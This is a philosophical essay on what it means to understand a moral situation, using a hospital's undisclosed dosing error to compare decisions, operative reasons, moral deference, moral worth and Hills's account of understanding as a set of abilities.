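# How we judge whether someone understands a moral situation: decisions, reasons and manner

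## What is being claimed when we say that someone understands a moral situation?

Moral understanding means grasping why an act is right or wrong and how that bears on what to do. Philosophers distinguish it from merely having the right answer, but they disagree about what this grasp consists of. The distinction matters in ordinary cases. Suppose a hospital gave a patient the wrong dose of a drug. She came to no harm, and nobody told her about the mistake. At a meeting some weeks later, the chair asks four members of staff what the hospital should do, and all four say it should tell her.

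The administrator gives this answer because hospital policy requires staff to disclose errors. The junior doctor gives it because a senior colleague, whose judgment he trusts, said so. The hospital's lawyer thinks the patient might find out anyway and sue. The nurse thinks the hospital owes the patient the truth about what it did to her.

Minutes that recorded only the answers would contain the same two words four times. Yet we naturally think the nurse understands something that the other three have missed, or at least have shown no sign of understanding.

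### Verdicts and reasons

The two words in the minutes are a verdict, which is an answer to a moral question without the reasons for it, such as "tell her" or "that was wrong". A stated reason is the consideration someone offers in support of a verdict or an act. An operative reason is the consideration that in fact led them to it. The two often coincide, but they can differ. The lawyer may well know that "she might sue" will sound bad in the meeting. If he says instead that the hospital owes her the truth, his stated reason will match the nurse's word for word, but his operative reason will still be that she might sue.

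A right-making reason is a feature of the situation that makes an act right or wrong. The example assumes that telling the patient is right because she is entitled to know what the hospital did to her. Someone could object that the news would frighten her to no purpose, but the example requires only that some feature makes telling her right, and that it is possible to decide to tell her without considering that feature.

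Philosophers of action have a standard distinction close to this one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), Alvarez and Way separate normative reasons, which favour an act, from motivating reasons, for which someone acts. They imagine a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a reason in favour of it and may also be her reason for introducing it. A corrupt Chancellor might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, but that does not justify the tax.

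"Operative" here refers to motivating reasons. Right-making reasons are a narrower class than normative ones. The policy and the threat of a lawsuit are normative reasons for telling the patient, since employees have some reason to follow policy and hospitals have some reason to stay out of court. But her claim to the truth would be just as strong if there were no policy and she would never find out. The senior colleague's word may be good evidence that telling her is right, but it is hardly what makes it right.

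Operative reasons have two complications that matter later. The first is that an operative reason can be false. In Alvarez and Way's example, Othello's reason for killing Desdemona is that she has been unfaithful, which he believes but is false. The lawyer could be in a similar position, since the prospect of a lawsuit moves him even if a patient who came to no harm could not win one.

The other complication is that a person can accept two reasons and act on only one. Someone who hoovers early in the morning may believe both that there will be no time later and that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, but be hoovering for only one of those reasons. Similarly, the lawyer might sincerely say that the hospital owes the patient the truth, but be speaking up because of the lawsuit. His stated reason is then true and he believes it, but it isn't his operative reason. This case is harder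 to judge than one where he is bluffing, because he isn't lying.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also describes two roles for normative reasons. They explain whether a person ought to do something, and they are what is worth considering when she decides. If a joke will embarrass someone, that may be why one ought not to tell it, and a person who deliberates well keeps quiet for that reason. Likewise, the nurse based her decision on what makes telling the patient right, and her claim to understand rests first on that. Accounts of moral understanding disagree about whether she needs anything more and, if so, what.

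### Criterion and symptom

Nobody can observe the nurse's understanding directly, so people judge it by signs. A sign can be connected with what it indicates in two different ways, which Ludwig Wittgenstein distinguished with the words "criterion" and "symptom". Hertzberg's *Wittgenstein on Criteria and Practices* (2022) explains the difference with football. The ball crossing the line in play is the criterion for a goal, because that is what "goal" means in football. The roar of the crowd is a symptom. A passer-by outside the stadium can tell from the roar that the home side has scored, but only because experience has taught them that the two go together. We answer "when do we say that…?" with criteria, and typically answer "what makes you think that…?" with symptoms.

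It is hard to say when someone has begun to understand something. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein gives the example of a pupil learning to write out numbers. The teacher gets him to write the series from 0 to 9, then continues it and points out how the same digits come round again in the units, and then in the tens. If the pupil eventually goes on by himself as the teacher would, he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must go before anyone has the right to say so, and answers that one cannot state a limit. Getting it right once in a hundred attempts is not enough and getting it right often is, but no particular number marks the start of understanding.

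Continuing a series correctly is a criterion of understanding it, and not merely a result, because it is part of what people mean when they say that someone has understood. Wittgenstein considers whether the understanding could instead be a state inside the pupil that produces the correct numbers. In his example, one man writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another, who has been watching, suddenly says that he can go on. The formula n² + n − 1 may have occurred to him, or he may have noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10. He may only have had the feeling "that's easy!", with a quick intake of breath, and written down 41. None of these is what it is to understand the series, since even the formula could occur to someone who had no idea what to do with it. The intake of breath is at most a symptom of understanding.

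Even so, someone can meet a criterion for understanding without understanding. Wittgenstein imagines a man who pretends to read Cyrillic script by learning a Russian sentence by heart and saying it aloud while looking at the printed words. His audience relies on the evidence people ordinarily use to judge that someone is reading, and is wrong. A member of the hospital's staff could likewise pick up the phrase "the hospital owes her the truth" on a training course and repeat it without understanding it.

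We could test the man by handing him a page he has never seen, and the member of staff by presenting a different case. These tests give us more signs of the same kind, which can override the earlier ones, but they don't let us observe the understanding itself. Feelings would not settle the question either. Wittgenstein describes a fluent reader who reads an unfamiliar text aloud while a drug gives him the sensation of reciting it from memory. It would be odd to conclude from that sensation that he was not reading.

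Meeting the criteria for something is therefore different from its being the case. *Anti-Realist Semantics* (1982) illustrates this with another of Wittgenstein's examples. The criteria for someone else's having a red image in mind are what he says and does, but having the image does not consist in saying and doing those things. To hold that it did would be behaviourism, which Wittgenstein disavowed.

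Philosophers dispute whether this notion of a criterion is coherent. *Second Thoughts about Criteria* (Wright, 1984) sets out and then questions the orthodox reading, on which criteria are public, a concept can have several of them, and they are necessarily good evidence, though further information can still defeat them. If a criterion can be met when the thing it is evidence for is absent, it is unclear what makes it more than a very reliable symptom.

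Hertzberg thinks that a passage in Wittgenstein's earlier Blue Book misdirected the whole debate. In that passage, the criterion of the disease angina is a particular bacillus, and an inflamed throat is only a symptom. Such a criterion cannot mislead, because it defines the disease. But of the 41 remarks in the *Investigations* that contain the word "criterion", Hertzberg counts 39 about things we attribute to people, such as sensation, understanding and reading. A looser sense of the word fits these better, in which a criterion is a sign that counts in favour of applying a concept because of what the concept means, though other signs can override it.

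The distinction is useful for moral understanding even if that dispute is never settled. The nurse's twenty years of service and the ethics course she passed are at best symptoms of understanding. If researchers found that long service makes people callous about errors, nobody would have to change what they mean by "understands". Her ability to say why the patient should know, and what would change if the patient had asked not to hear about such things, is more closely tied to the concept. If someone could never do anything like this, it would be hard to see how "she understands" means more than "she said the right thing".

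What counts as enough to show understanding also depends on who is being judged. Wittgenstein points out that people apply the word "read" differently to a beginner, who may be guessing from the context or reciting, and to a practised reader. Similarly, in the hospital case, "Tell her, obviously" is weak evidence of understanding from a student in his first week, but it may be enough from a nurse who has sat with dozens of patients after mistakes.

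### Understanding, credit, responsibility and moral concern

The claim that the nurse understands is separate from the claims that she deserves credit, that others can hold her responsible for what she does, and that they owe her moral concern in her own right. People easily take the first claim to include the others.

A person can understand what they ought to do and still earn no credit, because they don't do it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly describes a woman called Mary who realises that unless she promptly returns a friend's book, she will break a promise and cause unnecessary distress. She keeps the book anyway, because it is freezing outside or because she wants to finish the novel she is writing. Mary understands the situation and cares about promises, but not enough to go to the post office. Arpaly also argues that a person can earn praise for a right act without knowing that it is right,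 so the presence or absence of credit (philosophers speak of the act's moral worth) is a poor guide to whether someone understands.

Holding someone responsible is also different from saying that they understand. The patient can hold the hospital responsible, and demand an apology or sue, without having any view on whether a hospital, as distinct from the people who work there, understands anything. A seven-year-old who hears the story may see quite well why somebody should tell the patient, but few people would hold the child as responsible for such a decision as they would an adult.

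Someone can have a claim to moral concern without understanding moral situations. A patient under anaesthetic understands nothing but is still owed decent treatment, and so is a newborn, who has never understood a moral situation. Whether the capacity for moral understanding is enough to give an agent a claim to moral concern is a separate question, which we can't answer just by establishing that the agent understands.

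The four claims are usually all true of adult humans, so treating them as one claim does little harm. It does more harm with animals and machines. Someone who is certain that a machine deserves no praise, or no protection, may conclude that it understands nothing, but that does not follow. It also does not follow that we owe a machine something because it understands. Moral understanding is only a matter of whether the agent grasps why the act is right or wrong.

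### Decision, reasons, noticing and manner

The most obvious sign that someone understands a moral situation is the decision they make. A single decision is weak evidence, since people can reach the same one by different routes, but a wrong decision counts against understanding, and a long run of right ones across different cases counts in its favour. People also make finer judgments about decisions than whether they are right or wrong. Levy's 2004 doctoral thesis, *On Moral Understanding*, links judgments such as "cavalier", "banal" and "courageous" to the ways in which decision-making falls short of an ideal or otherwise departs from it.

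When we say that someone understands a moral situation, we may also be making a claim about their reasons, both the ones they state and the ones they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* says that how people work through a moral quandary reveals as much about their considered approach as the judgment they reach.

Both of these signs come after somebody has raised a question. At the meeting, the chair asked it and the four members of staff only had to answer. But somebody must first have looked at a chart and noticed that nobody had told the patient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls this moral uptake, which means picking out certain features of a situation as the ones that matter morally. Its example is the student who asked Jean-Paul Sartre, in occupied Paris, whether to stay with his mother or join the Free French. Before he could start to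 reason about what to do, he had to give his mother and the Free French an importance that he did not give to eating French cheese. Noticing is therefore a separate sign of understanding, and it tends to be harder to observe when somebody else raises the question.

The remaining sign is manner, meaning the tone, timing, occasion and wording of a moral remark, and the speaker's expression. The nurse may be right about what the hospital owes the patient and still announce it across the ward during visiting hours, in the tone she would use for a change to the lunch menu. Some people would say she lacked tact, while others would begin to wonder whether she had understood what she was saying.

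## Why is a correct decision not enough?

At the hospital meeting, the lawyer reached the right decision out of self-interest, and the junior doctor reached it by trusting a colleague. People can also reach the right decision by luck. Something different is missing in each case, and a person who acts out of self-interest may still understand the situation.

### Self-interest

Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, recalls Immanuel Kant's example of two shopkeepers who both give their customers the right change. One acts from duty and the other from self-interest, since a reputation for honesty is good for business. Kant never denied that the self-interested shopkeeper does the right thing. But he deserves no particular credit for it, and his giving the right change is no reason to think he understands why keeping some of it would be wrong.

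Arpaly thinks the shopkeeper's honesty would be accidental even if self-interest reliably made him honest. In practice it doesn't, since he could profit by cheating a child who can't count or a traveller who will never return. She asks us to imagine a world in which an invisible hand makes the profit motive lead reliably to right actions. The shopkeeper there would resemble someone who reads Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* for the scandal and only by accident is reading a superior novel. The scandal is irrelevant to the book's literary merit, just as the profit that attracts the shopkeeper to fair dealing is morally irrelevant.

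The shopkeeper's reason for giving the right change is therefore not the reason that makes it right. He may still be able to explain better than anyone why it is wrong to cheat a child out of her change. But we can't tell from his honesty whether he understands this, because he would act the same way either way.

### Luck

Someone can also sincerely want to do the right thing and succeed only by luck. After the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, some Jewish extremists said that the murder was horrible mostly because a Jew had killed a Jew. Arpaly imagines such an extremist, Ron, who believes that killing is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he refrains because he wants to do the right thing and believes, correctly, that killing her would be wrong.

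Ron has the concern for morality that the shopkeeper lacks, but he is mistaken about what makes killing Tamara wrong. He thinks it is wrong because she is Jewish, and if she were not, he would conclude just as sincerely that killing her was permissible.

A manager at the hospital might make a milder mistake of the same kind. Suppose he thinks the hospital owes honesty only to patients who pay for their own treatment, and this patient has paid. He will sincerely say "tell her", but nobody could predict from that answer what he would say about a patient who hadn't paid.

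### Moral deference

Moral deference is adopting a moral verdict because someone else holds it. People defer on most other subjects without objection. In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) uses a map application to get around New York and sees nothing wrong with that. He then imagines an application called Google Morals, which answers moral questions just as reliably. A user who is unsure whether to eat a steak types in the question and follows the answer. To Howell and many others, this seems a bad way to form moral beliefs, even if all the answers are correct.

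Deference in this sense is narrower than taking advice. Howell counts someone as deferring only if their belief still depends on another person's, not if the other person's belief merely prompted it. If the junior doctor had asked his colleague why the patient should know, and had understood the reason for himself, he would no longer be deferring.

Whether it is a problem to rely on someone else's answer also depends on the question. There is little wrong with trusting a scientist about which animals can suffer, even if that leads to a verdict about eating meat. Howell is more uneasy about someone who asks a priest to weigh values they already hold, such as honesty against honouring their parents. He is most uneasy when the person asks the priest which values to hold.

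Paulina Sliwa, a philosopher who defends moral deference, describes a case that makes it look very bad. As *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* retells it, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He believes saving the child would be good, but it would ruin his expensive new suit, and he can't decide what to do. Nobody else is there, so he phones a friend he considers reliable. The friend tells him to save the child, and he does.

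Sam now has a true belief from a good source, and the child is alive. But he doesn't seem to see why the child matters more than the suit. He might have to phone again if a different child were drowning, or if he were wearing an old suit.

Sliwa thinks that cases like this mislead us about deference. According to Hills, Sliwa argues that we are disturbed by such people's ignorance of something so basic, and that there is nothing wrong with asking others to find out. Hills's own example is less extreme. A person wonders whether it is acceptable to eat meat, asks a friend, and adopts her answer without hearing any reasons for it. Sliwa's explanation here is that the question is so controversial that nobody could reasonably expect to find a reliable adviser. She adds that people sometimes ask others what is right to avoid responsibility, and that we may be objecting to this.

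These points explain some of the unease, but Google Morals is stipulated to be reliable, and Howell thinks something would still be wrong with people who simply deferred to it. He also considers people who defer to their former selves. A man with amnesia who discovers that he used to believe his wife's name was Lanie should probably believe it again. But if he has forgotten his values and discovers that he used to believe abortion was wrong, it seems odd for him to readopt that belief just because he once held it. He has no special reason to suspect that his former self was lying or was a worse judge than he is now. This argument won't persuade readers who don't share the intuition that readopting the belief is odd. For those who do, unreliable advisers can't fully explain the unease about moral deference.

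Hills thinks a person who defers to others about what is right does not grasp the reasons why it is right. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because someone told him it was right may have excellent motives, but he has not chosen the act for the reasons that make it right.

Howell thinks more is missing than that. He describes Urkel, who has mastered moral theory but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google whether causing unnecessary pain is bad, learns that it is, and can then work out and explain everything that follows. Howell grants that Urkel understands but still finds him seriously deficient, because his moral beliefs are not connected to his feelings or desires. Someone can likewise accept on good authority that *Aida* is a great opera without wanting to hear it. That is harmless, but we would worry about someone who learned on authority that suffering is bad and felt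 nothing when he saw it.

Hills replies that coldness isn't peculiar to deference. Someone can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care much, while someone else can hear it from a friend and give money. That seems correct. Coldness often goes with moral deference, but someone who is only deferring always lacks a reason of his own for the verdict.

### Does the agent have to know that the act is right?

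Philosophers have mostly discussed these cases in terms of credit, or moral worth. Arpaly gives the example of two people who donate the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other purely because her accountant urged her to. The donations are equally desirable, but the compassionate donor deserves more praise. It is harder to say exactly why.

Arpaly answers that the donor responds to what makes the donation right, such as the hunger it will relieve. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (Markovits, 2010) defends a similar view, called the Coincident Reasons Thesis. On this thesis, an act has moral worth when the agent's reasons for acting match the reasons that morally justify the act. The donor doesn't have to think about right and wrong.

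Sliwa disagrees. She holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it because they care about doing what is right and know that this act is right.

Both views deny credit to the self-interested shopkeeper, who is not thinking about his customers' claim to their money or about doing right. Both can also deny Ron credit. For Arpaly and Markovits, he doesn't earn it because a morally irrelevant feature moved him. Sliwa can say that he doesn't know that killing Tamara would be wrong, because he inferred it from a false principle, and a true belief inferred that way isn't knowledge.

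If Sam's friend is trustworthy, Sam knows from the phone call that the rescue is right. If he then wades in because he knows this, he meets Sliwa's condition. He doesn't meet Arpaly's, because neither his friend's word nor the bare fact that the rescue is right is what makes it right.

An example of Howell's supports Sliwa here. Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby tells the truth because the priest said it is, whereas Sally tells the truth because lying is wrong. Howell thinks Sally acts for the right reason, wherever her knowledge came from. Arpaly could answer that "lying is wrong" only states the verdict, and that Sally still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

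The main argument for requiring knowledge is that a good motive can produce a right act by accident. Arpaly quotes Barbara Herman, a Kantian philosopher, who holds that an agent must be interested in the rightness of what she does, because otherwise it is an accident that she does right. Suppose that a porter at the hospital wants to tell the patient about the wrong dose because she would want to know, which is at least part of what makes telling her right. He would just as happily tell her what is wrong with the woman in the next bed, since she would want to know that too, so it is luck that telling her about the dose violates nobody's privacy.

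*Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions* (Coates, 2021) defends the right-making view against this objection by appealing to conditional reasons, which count in favour of an act only if some condition holds. In the porter's case, the defence might be that "she would want to know" favours telling her only if the information is hers to have. Because the porter ignores that condition, he hasn't responded to the right-making reason, so Arpaly and Markovits don't have to give him credit. The defence is plausible, but it makes their view more demanding, because responding to a reason now includes some sensitivity to when it stops being one.

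Markovits also acknowledges that her view has implausible implications when combined with utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness. A man who jumps into a river to save his daughter, for example, is thinking about her, not about the total happiness in the world. If only that total makes the rescue right, he rescued her for the wrong reason and earns no credit. Markovits treats this conflict as an objection to utilitarianism.

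### Huckleberry Finn

The standard test case for both views is Mark Twain's novel *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy running away from home, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Like everyone around him, Huck believes that helping a slave escape is stealing from the owner. He is tormented by guilt towards Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed him. He looks for an excuse not to turn Jim in, finds none and decides to do it. When he gets the chance, he can't go through with it. He concludes that he is weak and may as well give up on being good.

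Jonathan Bennett, who brought the example into philosophy in 1974, thought Huck was just too soft-hearted to hand Jim over. Arpaly agrees that if this were all, Huck would deserve no praise. She compares it to people's tendency to favour animals with big eyes, which isn't acting for reasons. But she thinks there is another way to read Huck, whom she calls "a good boy with imperfect knowledge". On the raft, he keeps noticing that Jim talks, thinks and worries much as he does, and he comes to see Jim as a person without ever reflecting on it. He even finds himself apologising to Jim, which the racist views he professes would make unthinkable. If he can't turn Jim in because Jim is a person, he has acted for the right-making reason.

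On Sliwa's view, Huck deserves no credit on either reading, because he is convinced that he is doing wrong and so can't act on the knowledge that he is doing right. But if Huck had cared more about doing what he believed was right, he would have sent Jim back into slavery, and it seems perverse to mark him down for not caring enough. A defender of Sliwa could say that readers admire Huck's character rather than his action, and that someone with a good heart can still do the right thing by accident.

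A position between the two requires know-how. On this view, Huck deserves credit if he knows how to respond to the fact that Jim is a person, even though he would deny that he is doing right, much as someone can speak grammatically but state the rules wrongly. This fits the case better than Sliwa's condition does, but we still need to say when a good response shows know-how and when it is just a reliable habit.

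Twain's Huck may not fit these philosophers' accounts of him. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel supports neither Bennett's lesson nor Arpaly's, especially given the last part of the book. In those chapters Jim is a captive again, and Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's ridiculous plan for freeing him, which keeps Jim locked in a hut for weeks while Tom adds details from adventure stories. Most of us would not treat someone that way once we had come to see them as a full person. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, also asks whether philosophers have identified the right motives in the story. These doubts matter more for literary criticism than for the theory of moral worth, because Arpaly can stipulate a boy who fits her description and ask whether he deserves credit.

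Credit remains a poor guide to understanding on either theory. Arpaly credits Huck even though he thinks he is doing wrong, and Sliwa credits Sam even though he can't say why his action is right. Whether someone can understand a situation and still get the verdict wrong is a separate question.

### When deferring is the responsible thing to do

It would be unfair to make the junior doctor look worse than a colleague who guesses. He is new, knows he might misjudge what patients want to hear, and asked someone with more experience. If he had insisted on working it out for himself and got it wrong, the patient would have suffered.

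Almost everyone in this debate accepts some version of this point. Howell says that young children must defer if they are to become moral agents at all, that sociopaths often should, and that ordinary adults should in an emergency. If there is a fault, he thinks it is in the agent, not in the act of deferring. His character Gary the Googler has moral intuitions but does not trust them, and fears that studying ethics would only make him confidently wrong. So he looks up every moral question and follows the answer. Howell calls Gary "rather reflective and responsible", given how little Gary thinks of his own judgment, but still finds him troubling.

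Hills takes a more realistic example from Karen Jones. Peter is committed to opposing sexism and can spot blatant cases, but he is bad at recognising subtler ones. Women he knows tell him that certain men are sexist, and he can't see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. He has good evidence that they see something he misses, and waiting until he can see it himself would mean ignoring them.

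Some philosophers argue that deferring to someone else's moral judgment can earn full credit. Hills reports that Markovits compares it to taking medicine on a doctor's advice. The advice is a good reason to take the medicine, so a patient who acts on it seems to do the right thing for the right reason. Hills objects that this makes it hard to say what the doctor has that the patient lacks. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* reports David Enoch's argument that asking for advice can give an act moral worth because it is the best thing an ignorant person can do. *A plea for moral deference* rejects the assumption that there is anything wrong with deferring.

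Hills regards deferring to others on moral questions as less than ideal, but sometimes acceptable. A temperate person would have one glass of wine, but not everyone should try to do the same, because some people can't stop at one. Similarly, a person whose moral judgment is poor may do better to find someone who can tell him what to do. He doesn't lose any understanding by asking, because he didn't understand the question to begin with, and knowing the right answer may make it easier to work out why it is right.

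All this is a good defence of the junior doctor's conduct, but it isn't evidence that he understands why the patient should know, and he could readily admit that he doesn't.

### Would a long record of correct decisions be enough?

Perhaps a correct decision is weak evidence of understanding only when we consider it alone. Anyone can be right once by luck or for a bad reason, but someone who has been right a hundred times surely understands something.

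How much a record proves depends on how likely someone without understanding would be to produce the same one. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a member of staff is one of two kinds of person, and we think each equally likely. One kind understands when and why patients should hear about errors and gives the right verdict 95% of the time. The other follows a rough rule, "always tell the patient", which gives the right verdict 90% of the time because most cases are simple. Suppose also that getting one case right doesn't make either kind more likely to get the next one right.

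Suppose this person now gives ten correct verdicts in a row. Out of 100 people who understand, about 60 would manage that (0.95 multiplied by itself ten times is about 0.60). Out of 100 who follow the rule, about 35 would. So about 60 of the 95 people with perfect records understand, which raises the probability that this person understands from 50% to only about 63%. If the eleventh verdict is wrong, the probability drops to about 46%.

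Correct verdicts are stronger evidence of understanding in cases where the rough rule usually fails, such as when the patient has asked not to hear about harmless mistakes, or when explaining the error may mean revealing another patient's diagnosis. If people who follow the rule are right in only 20% of such cases, while people who understand are still right in 95%, then about 90 in 100 of those who understand will get two of these cases right, compared with 4 in 100 of those who follow the rule. Two correct verdicts therefore raise the probability that someone understands from 50% to about 96%. Raising it that far with ordinary cases would take 58 correct verdicts in a row, which only about one in twenty of the people who understand would achieve.

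We assumed that people who understand do as well on hard cases as on easy ones, which may be too generous. But even if they were right on only 60% of hard cases, two correct verdicts would still raise the figure to 90%. We also assumed that one verdict doesn't affect the chances of the next, which makes a long record look like stronger evidence than it is. The choice of cases matters much more than their number. A rule that works for one routine dosing error will also work for the next nine, so ten such cases show little more than one does.

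Cases where a rough rule fails are hard to choose in practice. Howell notes that we seem to need to know the right answers already to establish someone's record, and people often disagree about the answers in these cases. He points out that we can check someone on questions we are able to judge and then trust them on others. This helps us decide whose advice to take, but it helps less with testing for understanding, because a person who understands and a person who follows the rule give the same verdict on the easy questions.

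Even well-chosen cases can rule out only the explanations that predict mistakes on them. Suppose Gary, instead of following a rough rule, types each question into an application that is right 95% of the time on easy and hard cases alike. He is then exactly as likely to produce any given record of verdicts as an equally accurate person who understands. If we start out 50% confident that Gary understands, we will still be 50% confident after a thousand correct verdicts.

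## What can a person who understands why an act is wrong do that others cannot?

Gary gets his verdicts from an application, so they can't show whether he understands anything. We would learn more by giving him a verdict and asking for the reason, or by giving him the reason and asking whether it also applies to a different patient. Hills thinks moral understanding consists in abilities such as finding the reason for a verdict and judging whether it applies to another case.

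### Hills's six abilities

Hills's list has six items. Riaz (2014) quotes it in full in *Moral understanding and knowledge* before criticising it. Hills uses p for the moral verdict and q for the reason it is true. In the hospital case, p could be "it was wrong not to tell the patient", and q "the hospital gave her the wrong dose and let her go home thinking her treatment had gone to plan".

A person who understands why an act is wrong can follow someone else's explanation of it. Suppose the nurse tells the junior doctor that it was the patient's body, so it wasn't up to the staff to decide that she didn't need to know. If he follows the explanation, he will see why "but she came to no harm" doesn't answer it. If he doesn't, he may remember every word and still think that the lack of harm shows the act wasn't wrong.

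A person who understands why an act is wrong can also explain why in his own words. Someone who has only learned the sentence "the hospital owes her the truth" on a training course can only repeat it. If the patient's daughter can't see what the hospital owes anyone when nobody got hurt, a doctor who understands might ask how she would feel if her bank had lost her savings for a day and put them back before she noticed.

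The next ability is drawing the conclusion p from q. A colleague describes what happened, without saying what she thinks of it, and the doctor concludes that it was wrong. How much this proves depends on the wording of q. If the colleague says that the hospital "hid something she had every right to know", her description already implies that the act was wrong. A better test is to state the relevant facts plainly and mix them with others, such as that the ward was short of staff and the patient had been rude.

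Someone who understands why the first patient should be told can recognize the same reason in a similar case. Suppose another patient agreed to an operation by an experienced surgeon, but a trainee performed it, perfectly, and nobody told the patient. The hospital's policy on disclosing errors doesn't apply, because there was no error, but he will see that this patient should be told too. He will also notice when the reason is missing. If the nurse had drawn up the wrong dose but thrown it away in time, the hospital would have done nothing to the first patient, and there would be much less to tell her.

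The last two abilities are the reverse, since they involve finding the reason for a given verdict. If the chair says only that the hospital wronged the first patient, someone who understands can say how. He has to pick out the reason from several true statements, such as that nobody filled in the incident form and that the hospital risked a lawsuit. This is harder than putting the nurse's explanation into his own words, because nobody has given him an explanation.

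Finally, he can explain a verdict he is given about the similar case. If he is told that the hospital also wronged the patient whose operation went perfectly, he can say why. Someone who thinks the first case was wrong because the dose was wrong will look for a surgical error and not find one.

Hills means these abilities to extend beyond medicine and wrongdoing. Her example in *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement* (2015) is a person who understands why giving to charity is good. That person can say that giving helps people in great need, and can work out what follows if the charity is inefficient or there are other ways to help.

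Each ability comes in degrees, and so does understanding. But Hills thinks a person can know why an act is wrong without having these abilities. If a trustworthy colleague tells the junior doctor that silence was wrong because the patient was entitled to know, the doctor knows why it was wrong, but he may still not know what to say about the trainee surgeon.

### Is understanding a kind of knowledge?

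Riaz thinks this contrast is a mistake. On her view, to understand why P is to know, for some Q, that P because Q. In her example, from Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma mocks the talkative Miss Bates with a joke at a picnic, and Mr Knightley later tells Emma that she behaved badly. Miss Bates is poor and will probably become poorer, she has known Emma since Emma was a baby, and others will follow Emma's example in how they treat her. Mr Knightley's understanding is his knowledge that these facts made the joke wrong. No one outside a philosophy seminar would expect him to know why such facts make an act wrong.

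People can know a reason without grasping it. The philosopher Stephen Grimm gives the example of his Volkswagen, whose gauges all went dead. The mechanic told him that the ignition switch was faulty. Grimm had every reason to believe this, but he couldn't see how a bad switch would affect the gauges.

Riaz replies that Grimm did know why his gauges were dead but knew very little about it, while the mechanic also knew why a bad switch has that effect. Riaz sees no need for a special mental state called grasping, because grasping or seeing why something is so is a way of knowing why.

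She treats degrees of understanding as fuller and fuller answers to the question "why?". At the first degree, a person knows that P because Q. At the second, they also know that Q explains P because of R, and at the third they know why R matters to that explanation. The junior doctor might know only that silence was wrong because the patient didn't know about the dose. The nurse might also know that this matters because it was the patient's body, and that whose body it was matters because the patient decides what others may do to hers. A person who knew enough of this would also know how the trainee's operation resembles the wrong dose and how the discarded syringe differs. This knowledge would give them the abilities Hills describes.

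This deals with Grimm's car, but I am less sure that it deals with every case. Suppose the junior doctor's colleague gives him a two-page explanation and he learns it by heart. By ordinary standards he knows that each sentence is true, yet he may be unable to use them. Riaz accepts that assenting to many truths isn't enough for grasping, so she has to say that there is something the doctor still doesn't know. It is hard to say what that is without mentioning the abilities on Hills's list.

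Hills also argues that understanding is compatible with a kind of luck that rules out knowledge. In one example, a school receives a batch of history books, all but one of them wildly inaccurate. A pupil who gets the accurate one by chance reads that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks the pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know why, since she could so easily have picked up another book.

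Riaz compares this to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit. We can see the pupil as lucky to have a good source, in which case she both knows and understands, or as the victim of a bad batch, in which case she does neither. Hills gets her result by switching between these views halfway. Riaz also tried such cases on her family and friends, native speakers of Urdu, who thought that understanding without knowledge didn't make sense. That is weak evidence, partly because the Urdu word *samajh* translates both "understanding" and "knowledge". In any case, the luck affects only whether the pupil knows some history. Her moral understanding lies in being able to conclude from the millions of killings that Stalin was evil, and nobody doubts that she can do that.

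### People who understand but can't explain

Four of the six abilities involve explanations, and both Riaz and Sliwa think Hills asks for too much here. Riaz describes Tara, who has learned a great deal about people from books, films and advising her friends. She lives in a deeply religious society and adapts her explanations to suit it without realising. Asked why something is wrong, she cites the oracle or the deity's will, even though her judgment really depends on something else. Riaz thinks Tara understands very well but can't give what Hills would count as the right explanation.

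This is plausible only if Tara doesn't depend on the oracle for her moral judgments. Riaz agrees that someone who believes Hitler was evil because the oracle says so fails to understand why he was evil. To find out whether Tara depends on it in this way, her friends could describe a cruel act on which the oracle has said nothing. If she judges it as readily as the others do, she understands more than her explanations suggested.

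Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills neglects the importance of first-hand experience. A nurse who once found out by accident that her own doctors had hidden a mistake from her may see at once what is wrong with hiding this one. The experience may have taught her something even if she can say no more than before about why hiding a mistake is wrong.

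Sliwa's main example is Julie, who is honest, caring and kind. Julie does the right thing in every situation because she responds to its morally relevant features. If someone asks her to explain, she shrugs and says it's just the right thing to do, or perhaps that it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks Julie obviously has deep moral understanding and just can't articulate it.

Hills wants more than this because she thinks people ought to be able to justify themselves to others, and Julie's answers will frustrate anyone who disagrees with her. But a person can be bad at justifying herself without having missed anything about the situation. Julie can still draw the right conclusions in this case and in similar ones, which are two of the abilities Hills lists. Her list seems to combine two skills, using moral reasons and stating them, which usually go together. When someone has only one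 of them, the skill of using reasons looks closer to what we mean by understanding.

### Can one person pass understanding on to another?

Hills quotes the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who says that when someone tells him his plan is immoral, he asks for their reasons, not their credentials. Hills thinks this is the right response because Coady is looking for an explanation that he can assess himself. On her account, the other person can give him the explanation but not the ability to use it.

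For Sliwa, understanding is knowledge, and people pass on knowledge by talking. If the junior doctor understands less than the nurse, it is because he can rule out fewer alternatives. He knows that silence was wrong because the patient was entitled to know. The nurse also knows that neither the policy nor the chance of the patient finding out made it wrong, and why neither would have been enough. If she tells him this, he may come to understand as well as she does.

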